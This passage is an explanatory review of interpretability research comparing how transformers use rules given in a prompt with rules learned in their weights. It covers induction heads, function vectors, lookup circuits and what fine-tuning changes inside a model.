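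The help runs mainly in one direction. Blocking in-context learning throughout training had little effect on the late strategy, but once the late strategy had fully formed, in-context learning never emerged. The researchers borrow the word "coopetition" from game theory for this mixture of cooperation and competition, and summarize it in a small model whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

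The vector $a$ represents the first-layer step of in-context learning, $d$ represents the first-layer step of the late strategy, and $b$ and $c$ represent the parts they share. Stars mark the correct values. The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only when all three of its parts are correct. Progress on $b$ and $c$ helps both strategies, while the last term penalizes keeping both $a$ and $d$. Because $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ has only 20, in-context learning forms first. But if $\mu$ is above zero, only the late strategy can bring the loss to zero, so $a$ eventually shrinks back to zero.

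If $\mu$ is zero, in-context learning persists. Singh and colleagues reasoned that its handicap was having to match two different drawings of the same character. When they put the exact query image in the context, in-context learning persisted in the small network and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer network with MLPs. The 12-layer result is only behavioral, because the weight swaps were done on the small network. In some two-layer networks with MLPs, in-context learning faded and then returned, which the simple account doesn't explain.

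### A gate between two predictors

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain the same shifts without describing circuits. Their model combines a predictor $g$, which sees only the query $x$ and memorizes its label, with a predictor $h$, which copies labels from the context $\tilde{x}$ (which includes the query):

$$f(\tilde{x}) = \alpha(\tilde{x})\,g(x) + \big(1-\alpha(\tilde{x})\big)\,h(\tilde{x})$$

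The gate $\alpha$ is 1 where $g$ has the lower expected error on new data and 0 elsewhere. The memorizing predictor improves with the number of times $N_x$ it has seen the input. With $C$ possible labels, its loss exceeds the best possible by about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N_x}{N_x}$$

For ten labels this is 0.21 after 100 examples, 0.03 after 1,000 and 0.004 after 10,000. The copying predictor always gives irrelevant labels some weight, so its loss never falls below a fixed floor, which is about 0.03 with one irrelevant label among eight and the constants that the researchers plot. The gate therefore uses the context for rare inputs and switches to memory as more examples of them accumulate. Ordinary gradient training can learn such a gate, because each new training example tests both predictors before they learn from it.

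Transformers trained on artificial data mostly behaved as the model predicts. They lost in-context learning sooner for common classes than for rare ones, and kept it when noise made memorizing unreliable. The one clear exception was on very noisy Omniglot images, where a network trained to rely on memory never did better than one trained to use the context, yet the transformer still lost in-context learning as the data grew.

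The model has separate predictors, but its success doesn't show that they are separate inside a transformer. A similar gate could describe the change of strategy in Singh and colleagues' two-layer network, even though both strategies there use the same second layer.

### Two mechanisms for using a prompt

One mechanism can also use both the prompt and stored knowledge. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A network can predict the next symbol by counting which symbols followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. It can also identify which training chain produced the sequence and use its stored probabilities, which takes less context but fails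 on new chains.

The counting method used an induction head, and the recall method used what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. In the recall method, the first layer encodes each pair of neighboring symbols, attention in the second layer averages these codes into one vector, and the final MLP combines that vector with the current symbol to make a prediction. When Gibson and colleagues patched the averaged vector from a chain B sequence into a chain A sequence, the network predicted according to chain B.

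The network went straight to recall when it had fewer than about 94 training chains, and learned to count first when it had more. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled this threshold, which supports the researchers' view that the two circuits race to form. Networks trained on slightly more chains than the threshold later switched from counting to recall. Gibson and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that this switch stops happening at around 7,000 chains, when the network can no longer store them all.

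In the Markov networks, both methods use the first attention layer to collect the previous symbol, and they differ in the second layer. In Singh and colleagues' network, both strategies shared the second layer, and the first layer changed. The evidence for the Markov networks comes from attention patterns and circuit tracing, not from transplanting layers, but it suggests that no particular stage of a transformer is always the shared one. A circuit is also not tied to one strategy, since a simplified task recognition head, trained on enough chains, could predict new chains without an induction head.

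Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate how much data each solution needs in a simpler setting. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) had described such transitions by fitting a mixture of two predictors to a network's behavior, whereas they derive the timing from the data. Each document comes from one of $D$ topics, and a topic is just a list of probabilities for $K$ words. For an unfamiliar topic, the best predictor counts how often word $a$ has occurred among the $t$ words so far:

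$$p(a) = \frac{\text{count}(a) + 1}{t + K}$$

The counting rule adds one to each word's count, so with a four-word vocabulary, a word that has occurred three times in six gets a probability of 4/10. A specialized predictor stores all the training topics and infers which one the text comes from. The counting rule is simple, and the amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on the number of topics. The specialized predictor has to estimate about $DK$ numbers, where $D$ is the number of topics and $K$ is the vocabulary size, so it emerges only when the training set has more words than that. With 512 topics and a 32-word vocabulary, the threshold is about 16,000 words of training text. One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely. Their loss on new topics first fell, then rose as they specialized.

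Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that in-context learning must eventually fade as the data grows, unless something restrains the network. This holds for their data because the specialized predictor is strictly better on the training topics. But in-context learning doesn't always fade when both strategies are available. It persisted in Singh and colleagues' experiment with identical images, and Bryan Chan's group saw no fading over millions of steps on artificial data that either strategy could solve.

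### Fine-tuning that gives a prompt access to stored facts

These experiments follow a single course of training. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate fine-tuning stage. It studies prompts such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the model has to infer that each landmark is followed by its country and then recall the Parthenon's country, which the prompt doesn't contain.

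A two-layer transformer was pretrained on artificial descriptions of 256 subjects, each with eight kinds of attribute. The filler words between a subject and its attribute indicated which kind was coming. The network learned the facts but scored almost zero on prompts made of subject-attribute pairs without filler words. After fine-tuning on such pairs for half the subjects, it also answered correctly for the other half, so fine-tuning had taught it a way to use facts it already had. The fine-tuned network also formed a distinct internal vector for each kind of attribute, and replacing one kind's vector with another's shifted its answers toward the second kind.

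A one-layer version suggests how this works. Here the filler words are random, except for one special word that indicates the kind of attribute. One head reads the subject and suppresses every attribute that doesn't belong to it. Another reads the special word and promotes every attribute of the right kind. Only the correct answer is promoted by the second head without being suppressed by the first. Fine-tuning can teach the second head to read the kind of attribute from the examples without changing the facts stored in the first. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, one or two training steps on selected matrices can achieve this. They don't update the matrix that holds the first head's facts, so the proof shows that this matrix doesn't need to change, but not that ordinary fine-tuning would leave it unchanged.

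If language models work this way, the prompted and fine-tuned antonym models could use the same stored knowledge and differ only in how they select it.

### Evidence from a large model

Experiments on small networks show that in-context and in-weights strategies can share parts, and that the training data affects whether they do. They don't establish how much large pretrained models share. Those models learn a great many tasks at once and have much more capacity, so they may reuse circuits less because they have room for separate ones, or more because they have more partly formed circuits to reuse.

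In a preliminary experiment, Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion weights, on the home cities of eight people. Half the names and cities were invented. They then put a conflicting statement in the prompt, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg", and asked where the person lived. The original model gave the city in the prompt all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times and gave the memorized city twice. For Kaitlyn, fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the memorized answer, Kingston, from −25.7 to −0.1. It made the memorized answer more probable even in the four cases where the model gave the city in the prompt.

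In the other two cases the model answered "Kxxh" and "Kjee", which were in neither the prompt nor the training data. Fine-tuning seems to have damaged its ability to copy an unfamiliar word, so competition from a stored fact may not explain the whole decline. The test also covers only eight facts and measures only answers. A stored city could override the prompt whether the model processes the two with the same attention heads or combines them only at the output.

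## How a model carries a rule given in its prompt

Researchers have to trace how a large model gets from the examples in its prompt to an answer before they can tell whether a prompted rule and a trained rule use the same attention heads or only produce the same output. They have identified two kinds of head that carry out much of this process. Induction heads copy tokens from earlier in the prompt, and function-vector heads write a vector that makes later layers perform a task.

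### Copying with induction heads

The natural continuation of the token sequence A B C A B is C, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how two kinds of attention head produce it. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about each token into the token after it, so the residual stream at C records that C followed B. At the final B, an induction head in a later layer forms a query vector that matches tokens that follow an earlier B. The key at C contains that record, so C gets the highest score, and the head copies C to the final position. The induction head's keys depend on the earlier head's output, a link that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls K-composition. Singh and colleagues' small network copied labels with the same two steps.

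The original evidence comes from Olsson and colleagues (2022), as summarized in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025). Olsson and colleagues studied transformers with one to three layers and no MLPs. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage grew at the point in training when induction heads appeared, and ablating the heads reduced it.

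The evidence from networks with MLPs is more mixed. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, but removing the strongest one significantly reduced copying in only three of them and had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that the two-layer induction circuit can combine evidence from partial matches as well as copy exactly, and finds that trained models do this.

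But copying alone can't produce an antonym. In "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, vanish →", the final token is an arrow, and the tokens after the earlier arrows are "cold", "short" and "late". An induction head that copies them would promote three wrong answers, so something else has to carry the rule.

### Extracting a function vector

Todd and colleagues looked for that something by testing every attention head in GPT-J. Their procedure has five steps:

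1. Run the model on many prompts that show a task $t$, such as antonyms, keeping only prompts that it answers correctly. Average each head's output at the last token. Call the average for head $j$ in layer $\ell$ $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$.
2. Shuffle the answers within the prompts so that the examples no longer show a rule. Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rises:

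$$\text{gain} = f\big(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

3. Repeat this for every head, average the gains over prompts and tasks, and rank the heads.
4. Add up the average outputs of the top heads, a set $\mathcal{A}$, to get the function vector for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j)\,\in\,\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

5. Add $v_t$ to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way up the network, and check whether the model performs the task.

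If the model gives "appear" a probability of 0.05 on a shuffled prompt and 0.12 after the replacement, the head's gain on that prompt is 0.07. For GPT-J, the set contains the top ten of the model's 448 heads. For Llama 2 70B, Todd and colleagues used 100 heads.

The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, translation and capital cities. The model got every test word right with ten examples in its prompt, so accuracy here measures how much of the prompted performance the vector restores.

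| Model and intervention | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unchanged | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J with the average state of one layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J with the function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, unchanged | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B with the function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Adding the vector in late layers had far less effect. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a computation in later layers instead of doing the task itself. This fits the idea that, for a familiar task, the prompt selects knowledge already in the weights.

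Because step 3 averages over tasks, the same heads supply the vector for antonyms and for capital cities, and only their outputs differ. Finding these heads active in a model fine-tuned on antonyms would therefore be weak evidence about how that model represents the rule.

The ranking requires many runs of the model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) describes a method that selects heads with only one forward pass. It predicts each head's output from its average attention pattern, then picks the heads whose outputs on task prompts differ most from the prediction. Vectors built from these heads transfer tasks about as well as those from the patching method.

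### Task vectors and where they form

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) found a similar effect at about the same time and called their vectors task vectors. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe and extend the method in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. The researcher gives the model several examples followed by a dummy query and saves the whole residual stream at the last token, at one layer. The researcher then gives the model a different query with no examples and replaces the state at the same layer and position with the saved one. The researcher tries several layers, and the middle ones usually work best.

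A task vector is a complete state that replaces another, while a function vector is a sum of selected heads' outputs that the researcher adds to an existing state. Task vectors are simpler to extract, but they don't show which components produced the rule.

Li and colleagues tested this on 14 simple tasks in three of Google's Gemma 3 models. On 12 of the tasks, vectors taken after more examples restored more accuracy. In the other two, the model had to count the colors or fruits in a list of three words. Vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the prompted accuracy on these two tasks, even though the models kept getting better at counting as they saw more examples. A model can evidently learn from its prompt without storing what it learned in a single state that works elsewhere.

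*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in small transformers trained from scratch on regression. Inserting a task vector cut the squared error to about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing, but the prompted network did even better. The vectors emerged only when no extra token separated inputs from answers, and they became less distinct in deeper networks, where the information seemed to spread across layers.

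Whether an extracted state can restore the task also depends on which token it comes from. Li and colleagues used prompts in which each question begins with "Q:" and each answer with "A:", and extracted states from several formatting tokens. Only the state from the colon just before the answer could reliably restore the task, but a simple classifier could identify the task from the state at nearly any token. Most of the prompt therefore carries information about the task, but in a form that triggers the task at only a few points. Detecting a prompted rule with a classifier doesn't show that the model is using the rule at that token, and a patch can fail because it uses the wrong token as well as the wrong layer.

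### Which kind of head matters more

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To score a head for induction, they fed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how strongly the head attended, at each token of the second copy, to the token that came after it in the first copy. The function-vector score was the gain from step 2 above, averaged over tasks.

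In seven models, no head was in the top 2% for both function vectors and induction. In the other five, the two top groups overlapped by 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors.

Because of this correlation, removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that write function vectors, which can make the results of an ablation study misleading. Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads, but this extra harm nearly vanished in models with more than a billion weights when they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. Removing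 function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-weight model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

The result reversed under Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token with how well it predicts the 50th. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads. The two groups were partly studying different abilities, since better prediction late in a long text can come from reusing names and phrases, while a ten-example prompt tests whether the model can apply a rule to a new word.

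Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction.

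They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also consider that these heads might do other things besides induction, which would dilute their induction scores, but they find this less convincing because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt accuracy. The stepping-stone idea doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Nor does the fact that induction appears first prove that the later mechanism needs it. In Singh and colleagues' small network, the later of two strategies didn't need the earlier one.

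How much a model relies on each kind of head also depends on its architecture and training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the ablations on models that gain layers during training and on models that run the same layers several times. Both relied more on induction heads than a standard model did, though function-vector heads remained important in all of them.

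Yang and colleagues found separate heads for task recognition and task learning, which suggests what induction heads contribute. Each possible label has a direction in the residual stream that raises its probability, so the labels "positive" and "negative" together define a plane. Recognition heads write strongly into this plane, which favors both labels over all other words. Learning heads write along the difference between the correct label's direction and those of the other labels.

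Induction heads resemble the recognition heads more than the learning heads. The top 10% of induction heads correspond to roughly the top 20% for recognition but only the top half for learning. In a sentiment prompt, induction heads would copy "positive" and "negative" from earlier answers, which narrows the choice to those two words but doesn't determine which one is correct. In the antonym prompt, copying "cold", "short" and "late" might similarly indicate the kind of word to come.

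### How separate examples become one rule

A function vector sits at the last token, but the examples are spread through the prompt. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information gets from the examples to the last token in Gemma-2 2B, on five tasks such as naming capitals and forming past tenses. They blocked the path between two positions by replacing the keys and values that the later position reads from the earlier one with those from a prompt of random words.

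In the simplest circuit, each answer token collects information from its own input, and the last token then collects it from all the answers. With only these paths and the path from the new input open, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on capitalization and capital cities. Bakalova and colleagues then added paths from earlier examples to later ones, from input to input or from answer to answer. With ten examples in the prompt, the model recovered at least 90% of its full accuracy on every task. The same paths were enough in the versions with 9 and 27 billion weights.

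The circuit has two steps. In the lower layers, each example's representation takes in information from the examples before it, which Bakalova and colleagues call contextualization. In the middle and upper layers, the last token aggregates these representations, largely through function-vector heads. To test what this second step carries, they fed it information from other prompts. The model stayed accurate when those prompts showed the same task with different words, but lost most of its accuracy when they broke the relation between inputs and answers. The information that reaches the last token from the examples is therefore about the task, and no longer depends on the particular words.

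The aggregation is close to simple addition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, let the last token see only one example and the query, and recorded the resulting function vector $v_i$. They did this for each example and fitted one weight $w_i$ for each position in the prompt, using the same weights across many prompts:

$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

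The sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the real function vector, with an average cosine of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). Adding the sum to prompts without examples also restored most of the real vector's effect. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction also adds up one term per example, but its terms are errors on the examples, while each term here represents a task. The addition therefore isn't evidence that the model performs gradient descent.

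Contextualization mainly changes how much each example counts. In a capitalization task, the pair "Rome → Rome" is ambiguous because it fits both capitalizing and copying, while "apple → Apple" clearly isn't copying. In prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one, function-vector heads attended more to the clear ones. They did so even when the examples couldn't exchange information, but contextualization strengthened the effect by improving the match between the last token's query and the clear examples' keys.

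### Heads that oppose the right answer

Some heads that respond to the examples make the answer that the examples support less likely. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models pairs of numbers labeled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum exceeds 7". Among the heads whose contributions depended on the labels, "writers" raised the probability of the correct label and "cancellers" lowered it.

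Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. In one combination, removing the writers lowered the log-odds of the correct label (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other label's) by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Removing both had almost no effect. An ablation can therefore have no net effect even when it removes parts with strong, opposing effects, which is a further reason to distrust null results when comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned one.

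These models could barely do the task. The combination with near-perfect cancellation had an accuracy of 54.6% with two possible answers, so the result may not hold for capable models. The roles also depend on the task. A group of cancellers from one of the number tasks supported the correct answer when the same model had to give antonyms.

### A lookup circuit for arbitrary labels

A pretrained model has seen antonyms in training, but a prompt can also give words meanings that the model has never seen. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) describes how three models with three to four billion weights handle such meanings. For example, a prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo". The prompt lists up to twelve labeled sentences and ends with a new sentence and an arrow.

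The circuit works like a lookup table. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, complaint or compliment, into the label token that follows it. The class is the key, and the label is the value. At the final arrow, other heads compute the class of the new sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare that class with the stored keys and copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao call these upper-layer heads readers and describe them as induction heads that match on a class instead of a token.

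Two experiments separate the effects of the keys and the values. When the researchers swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, the values at the label tokens in nine upper layers of Qwen3-4B accounted for 86% of the effect. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the log-odds of the correct label fell by 2.87, and the keys in those layers accounted for 2.35 of this. Replacing it with a sentence of the same class changed the log-odds by 0.08.

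The lookup also depends on whether a label has been repeated. Accuracy was about 20% with one example of each class, 60–80% with two and 96% with six. Heads in early layers detect whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the reader heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, because softmax makes attention weights sum to one, and they copy nothing useful. A repeated label lowers the first token's score, so the reader heads attend to the labels instead.

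Training data determines whether this switch forms. Gao and Gao trained small transformers from scratch and found no switch when looking up a label always helped. When they made the answer unpredictable in prompts without repeated labels, four of five networks learned the task, and all four developed a switch.

No single reader head is essential. Removing the most important one lowered the log-odds by 0.09, while removing twenty lowered them by 0.74. Another two dozen heads correct a bias toward the most recently seen label. Because ninety heads share the job, comparing only the top few in two models would reveal little about it.

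To test whether they had found the whole mechanism, Gao and Gao kept only the heads they had identified at the final arrow and replaced the outputs of all the others there. With 79 of its 1,152 heads, Qwen3-4B kept about 60% of its log-odds. With 189, it did better than the unmodified model, partly because many of the remaining heads lower the answer's log-odds.

One of their experiments bears directly on prompted and trained-in rules. They used labels with meanings of their own, such as "animal" and "food", either correctly or exchanged. With correct labels, the examples and the trained-in meanings favor the same answer, and with exchanged labels they conflict. If $R$ is the part of the log-odds that follows the examples and $P$ the part that follows the meanings, then the results for Qwen3-4B are

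$$R + P = 5.40, \qquad R - P = 0.35, \qquad \text{so} \quad R \approx 2.87, \quad P \approx 2.52$$

The part that follows the examples ran through the lookup circuit, although the circuit used more readers for word labels than for arbitrary ones. The part that follows the meanings instead depended heavily on MLPs outside the circuit, and some of the opposing heads suppressed it. For this kind of task, the prompted rule and the trained-in association seem to use largely different components and converge late in the network. But the trained-in association here comes from pretraining, and fine-tuning a model on the same labels might teach it to use other components.

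The circuit also survived the further training that turned the base model into a chat model. Gao and Gao tested the same 189 heads in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B without searching for a new set. With meaningful labels, these heads alone kept 79% of the part that follows the examples, while a random set of the same size kept none.

Their account covers only two-way classification of short sentences, in models of up to eight billion weights. Bakalova and colleagues had suggested that such a lookup might suffice for classification, while tasks with more varied inputs would need function vectors. That would match the distinction between a familiar task and an arbitrary code. A single vector can trigger the model's knowledge of opposites, but the meaning of "foo" exists only at the label tokens, so the model has to retrieve it from there.

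### One rule, several vectors

Even for a familiar rule, the function vector depends on how the prompt presents the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for seven concepts, including antonyms, from four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They presented each concept through open-ended questions in English and in another language, and through multiple-choice questions in English. The open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal. In Llama-3.1-70B, the vectors grouped by question format instead of by concept, with an average cosine of 0.90 within a format.

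Antonym vectors taken from different prompt formats changed the model's output in different ways. The researchers added each vector while the model processed a prompt that mixed antonyms with translation into French and ended with "salty", which the model would normally translate. The vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts raised the probability of the first pieces of French words for "sweet". The vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in that format begin with one.

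This seems to conflict with Todd and colleagues' finding that function vectors work across contexts. They tested 20 other prompt templates, and adding function vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%. But those templates varied only the wording and punctuation around open-ended pairs. Function vectors work well across similar prompts and less well when the form of the answer changes.

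The models also contain a more general representation. Opiełka and colleagues searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts showed the same concept, whatever the format. The sum of these heads' outputs, which they call a concept vector, raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points when taken from English, French and multiple-choice prompts. These heads were mostly different from the function-vector heads, with at most four of the top 20 shared in any of the four models.

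However, concept vectors had little effect on prompts without examples. They strengthened a task that the prompt already contained but couldn't start one. The researchers suggest that concept-vector heads may detect the concept while function-vector heads carry it out, or that concept-vector heads form a backup circuit that the model doesn't normally use. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

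Different vectors don't necessarily come from different heads. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another, they found the same function-vector heads as before. The same heads in the same model, with the same weights, can thus write nearly orthogonal vectors for one rule. The vectors may still have a part in common. If each consisted of a shared part of length 1, standing for "antonym", and a format part of length 3 at right angles to it and to the other vector's format part, their cosine would be only

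$$\frac{1}{1 + 3^2} = 0.1$$

*IA2* found that a prompted model and a fine-tuned copy produce different activations. Their function vectors may differ too, but that would not by itself show that the models use separate mechanisms. Researchers can extract function vectors from both models, but only the original needs examples in its prompt, which may explain some of the mismatch. A fairer comparison would first measure how much the original model's antonym vectors vary between prompt formats, and count only a larger gap between the two models as evidence that fine-tuning built something new. It would also test whether the vectors transfer between the models.

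## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

A prompt can only use components that a model already has, so prompting and fine-tuning can share machinery only where fine-tuning reuses those components. Studies of models before and after fine-tuning suggest that it usually reuses them for skills the model already had. The evidence on new skills is mixed.

### The same circuit, working better

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies entity tracking, which means keeping track of what is where. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". The paper compares Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna was fine-tuned on user conversations, while Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat with LoRA and FLoat without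 it.

The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, divided into four groups. At the first mention of Box F, one group collects information about the statement containing it. At the second mention, another group picks up that statement's position in the prompt. A third group carries this position to the last token, and the fourth uses it to find and copy "apple". The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in all four models, replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages.

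| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat | arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right. In the two arithmetic models, Goat and FLoat, the original 72-head circuit did better than the whole of Llama-7B. Arithmetic training had therefore improved the circuit or the MLPs around it, which the researchers left in place. But the 72 heads accounted for only part of the gain. When the researchers ran a new search in both models, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones and performed the same four functions.

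Prakash and colleagues also copied head outputs from Goat and FLoat into Llama-7B while the models processed the same prompt. Copying the fourth group's outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, but those outputs contain the answer, so the result is weak evidence of shared machinery. Copying the outputs that carry the position is a better test, because Llama-7B's own heads then have to use the position to find the object. Accuracy still rose substantially, so the models seem to encode position in compatible ways. The researchers caution that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models.

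Two recent studies found similar reuse in sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user that people often blame on post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, seven of the ten most influential early heads and nine of the ten most influential late heads were the same before and after instruction tuning. The average effect of the ten early heads that were strongest after tuning more than doubled. But choosing heads by their strength after tuning exaggerates the change, and a line fitted to the early heads gives an increase of only about a third.

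Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as "I think the answer is B", and counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the suggested one. In three models, resetting eight attention heads to their outputs without the cue reversed 69–92% of these switches across four kinds of cue. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into a post-trained model barely changed how often it switched, so post-training had not built cue-following into these heads' own weights. Most of the base models also followed cues in plain text.

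Fine-tuning mainly changed when the heads acted. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B rarely switched answers in chat format. After LoRA training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, it switched at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. The top eight heads from Meta's chat model accounted for 54–73% of these switches.

A prompt had part of the same effect as fine-tuning. On questions where a post-trained model gives in to the cue, adding eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the rate at which the base model gave in from 22% to 69%. Resetting six heads of the circuit undid about half of the switches that the turns caused. The same texts without chat roles didn't increase the cue's influence. This is direct evidence that a prompt and fine-tuning can activate the same heads, though for an existing habit rather than a newly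 learned rule. The evidence applies mainly to multiple-choice questions, because the circuit played only a modest role in free-form answers.

Later training can change the attention patterns of existing heads. In 12 of 13 comparisons, a final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of cues. Gupta and colleagues took two models from before and after this stage and ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For cues that suggest an answer, the swap moved each version 61–73% of the way to the other's behavior.

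### A thin layer over an old ability

Fine-tuning can also make an ability seem to disappear while leaving most of it intact. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small transformers to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In some cases, that letter was almost always *a*. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to count *b*'s, using strings that contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. A network can get these right by counting the *a*'s and adding one, and the evidence suggests that many did.

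The researchers call the step added by fine-tuning a wrapper. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and damaged the skill it had learned in fine-tuning. A simple classifier could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's residual stream, so the network was still computing it.

Wrappers were clearest when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was low. A higher rate could change more of the underlying computation. Networks that had practiced counting b's during pretraining tended to use that ability instead. An ability from pretraining therefore matters most when it nearly solves the new task and fine-tuning changes the weights only a little.

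Jain and colleagues found something similar in models trained to write simple English stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop using plot twists, and one method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%. After just 30 steps of training on twists, the share rose to 56%. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31% in the same number of steps. They warn that later fine-tuning could remove a safety wrapper just as easily. They revived abilities by pruning and further training, so their results don't establish that examples in a prompt could do the same.

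### Tasks the model could barely do

Much of the evidence for reuse comes from tasks that the original model could already do. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* and study mathematical tasks on which models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights started with low accuracy. They tracked each circuit's components (nodes) and the connections that carry one component's output to another (edges). Most nodes stayed the same during fine-tuning. Edges changed proportionally two to three times as much as nodes, with most additions and deletions in the middle layers. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit, though largely from existing components.

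The method may explain part of this difference. The circuits contained only the highest-scoring 5% of edges, and a node normally stays in such a circuit as long as one of its edges does, so nodes are bound to look more stable than edges. The circuit found before fine-tuning also describes how a model produces mostly wrong answers, so it is a poor baseline for a skill. Even if fine-tuning changes the connections, a prompt might produce some of the same changes, because the text determines where attention heads attend.

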